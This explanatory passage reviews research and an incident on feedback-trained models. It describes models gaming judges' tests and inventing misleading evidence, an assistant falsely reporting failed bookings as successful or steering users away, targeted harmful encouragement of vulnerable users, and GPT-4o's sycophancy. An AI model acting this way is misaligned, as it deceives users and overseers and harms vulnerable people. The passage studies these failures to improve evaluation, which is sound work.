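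The models had learned to make errors harder to find. On the questions, they invented better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of them. In one example, the program written after training passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training had passed 58.3% of the full set, and the judge could easily see its mistake. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

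These judges had not supplied the training reward, but they were still fooled because they took the same shortcuts as the people whose judgements the reward imitated. New raters alone therefore do not make a check independent. They also need something the original raters lacked, such as more time or access to the database.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case much closer to MultiWOZ. An assistant tries to book a flight or something similar, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down, and the assistant trained repeatedly on this feedback. Users tended to react badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

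Instead of lying, the assistant sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying but led the assistant to discourage bookings more often, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Comparing final databases wouldn't reveal either behaviour, because when the tool is broken, an honest assistant, a lying one and a discouraging one all leave the database unchanged.

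In another of their experiments, users asked for support with personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. A small panel of human testers could easily miss this. If 20 testers were drawn at random from such a population, the chance that none would belong to the vulnerable 2% is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real customers would reward it.

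On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

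Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users, and the results looked good. But the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to collect approval was likely to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impressions against, and it went with the users' ratings. It has since said that it will block a release because of such impressions even when the trial results look good.
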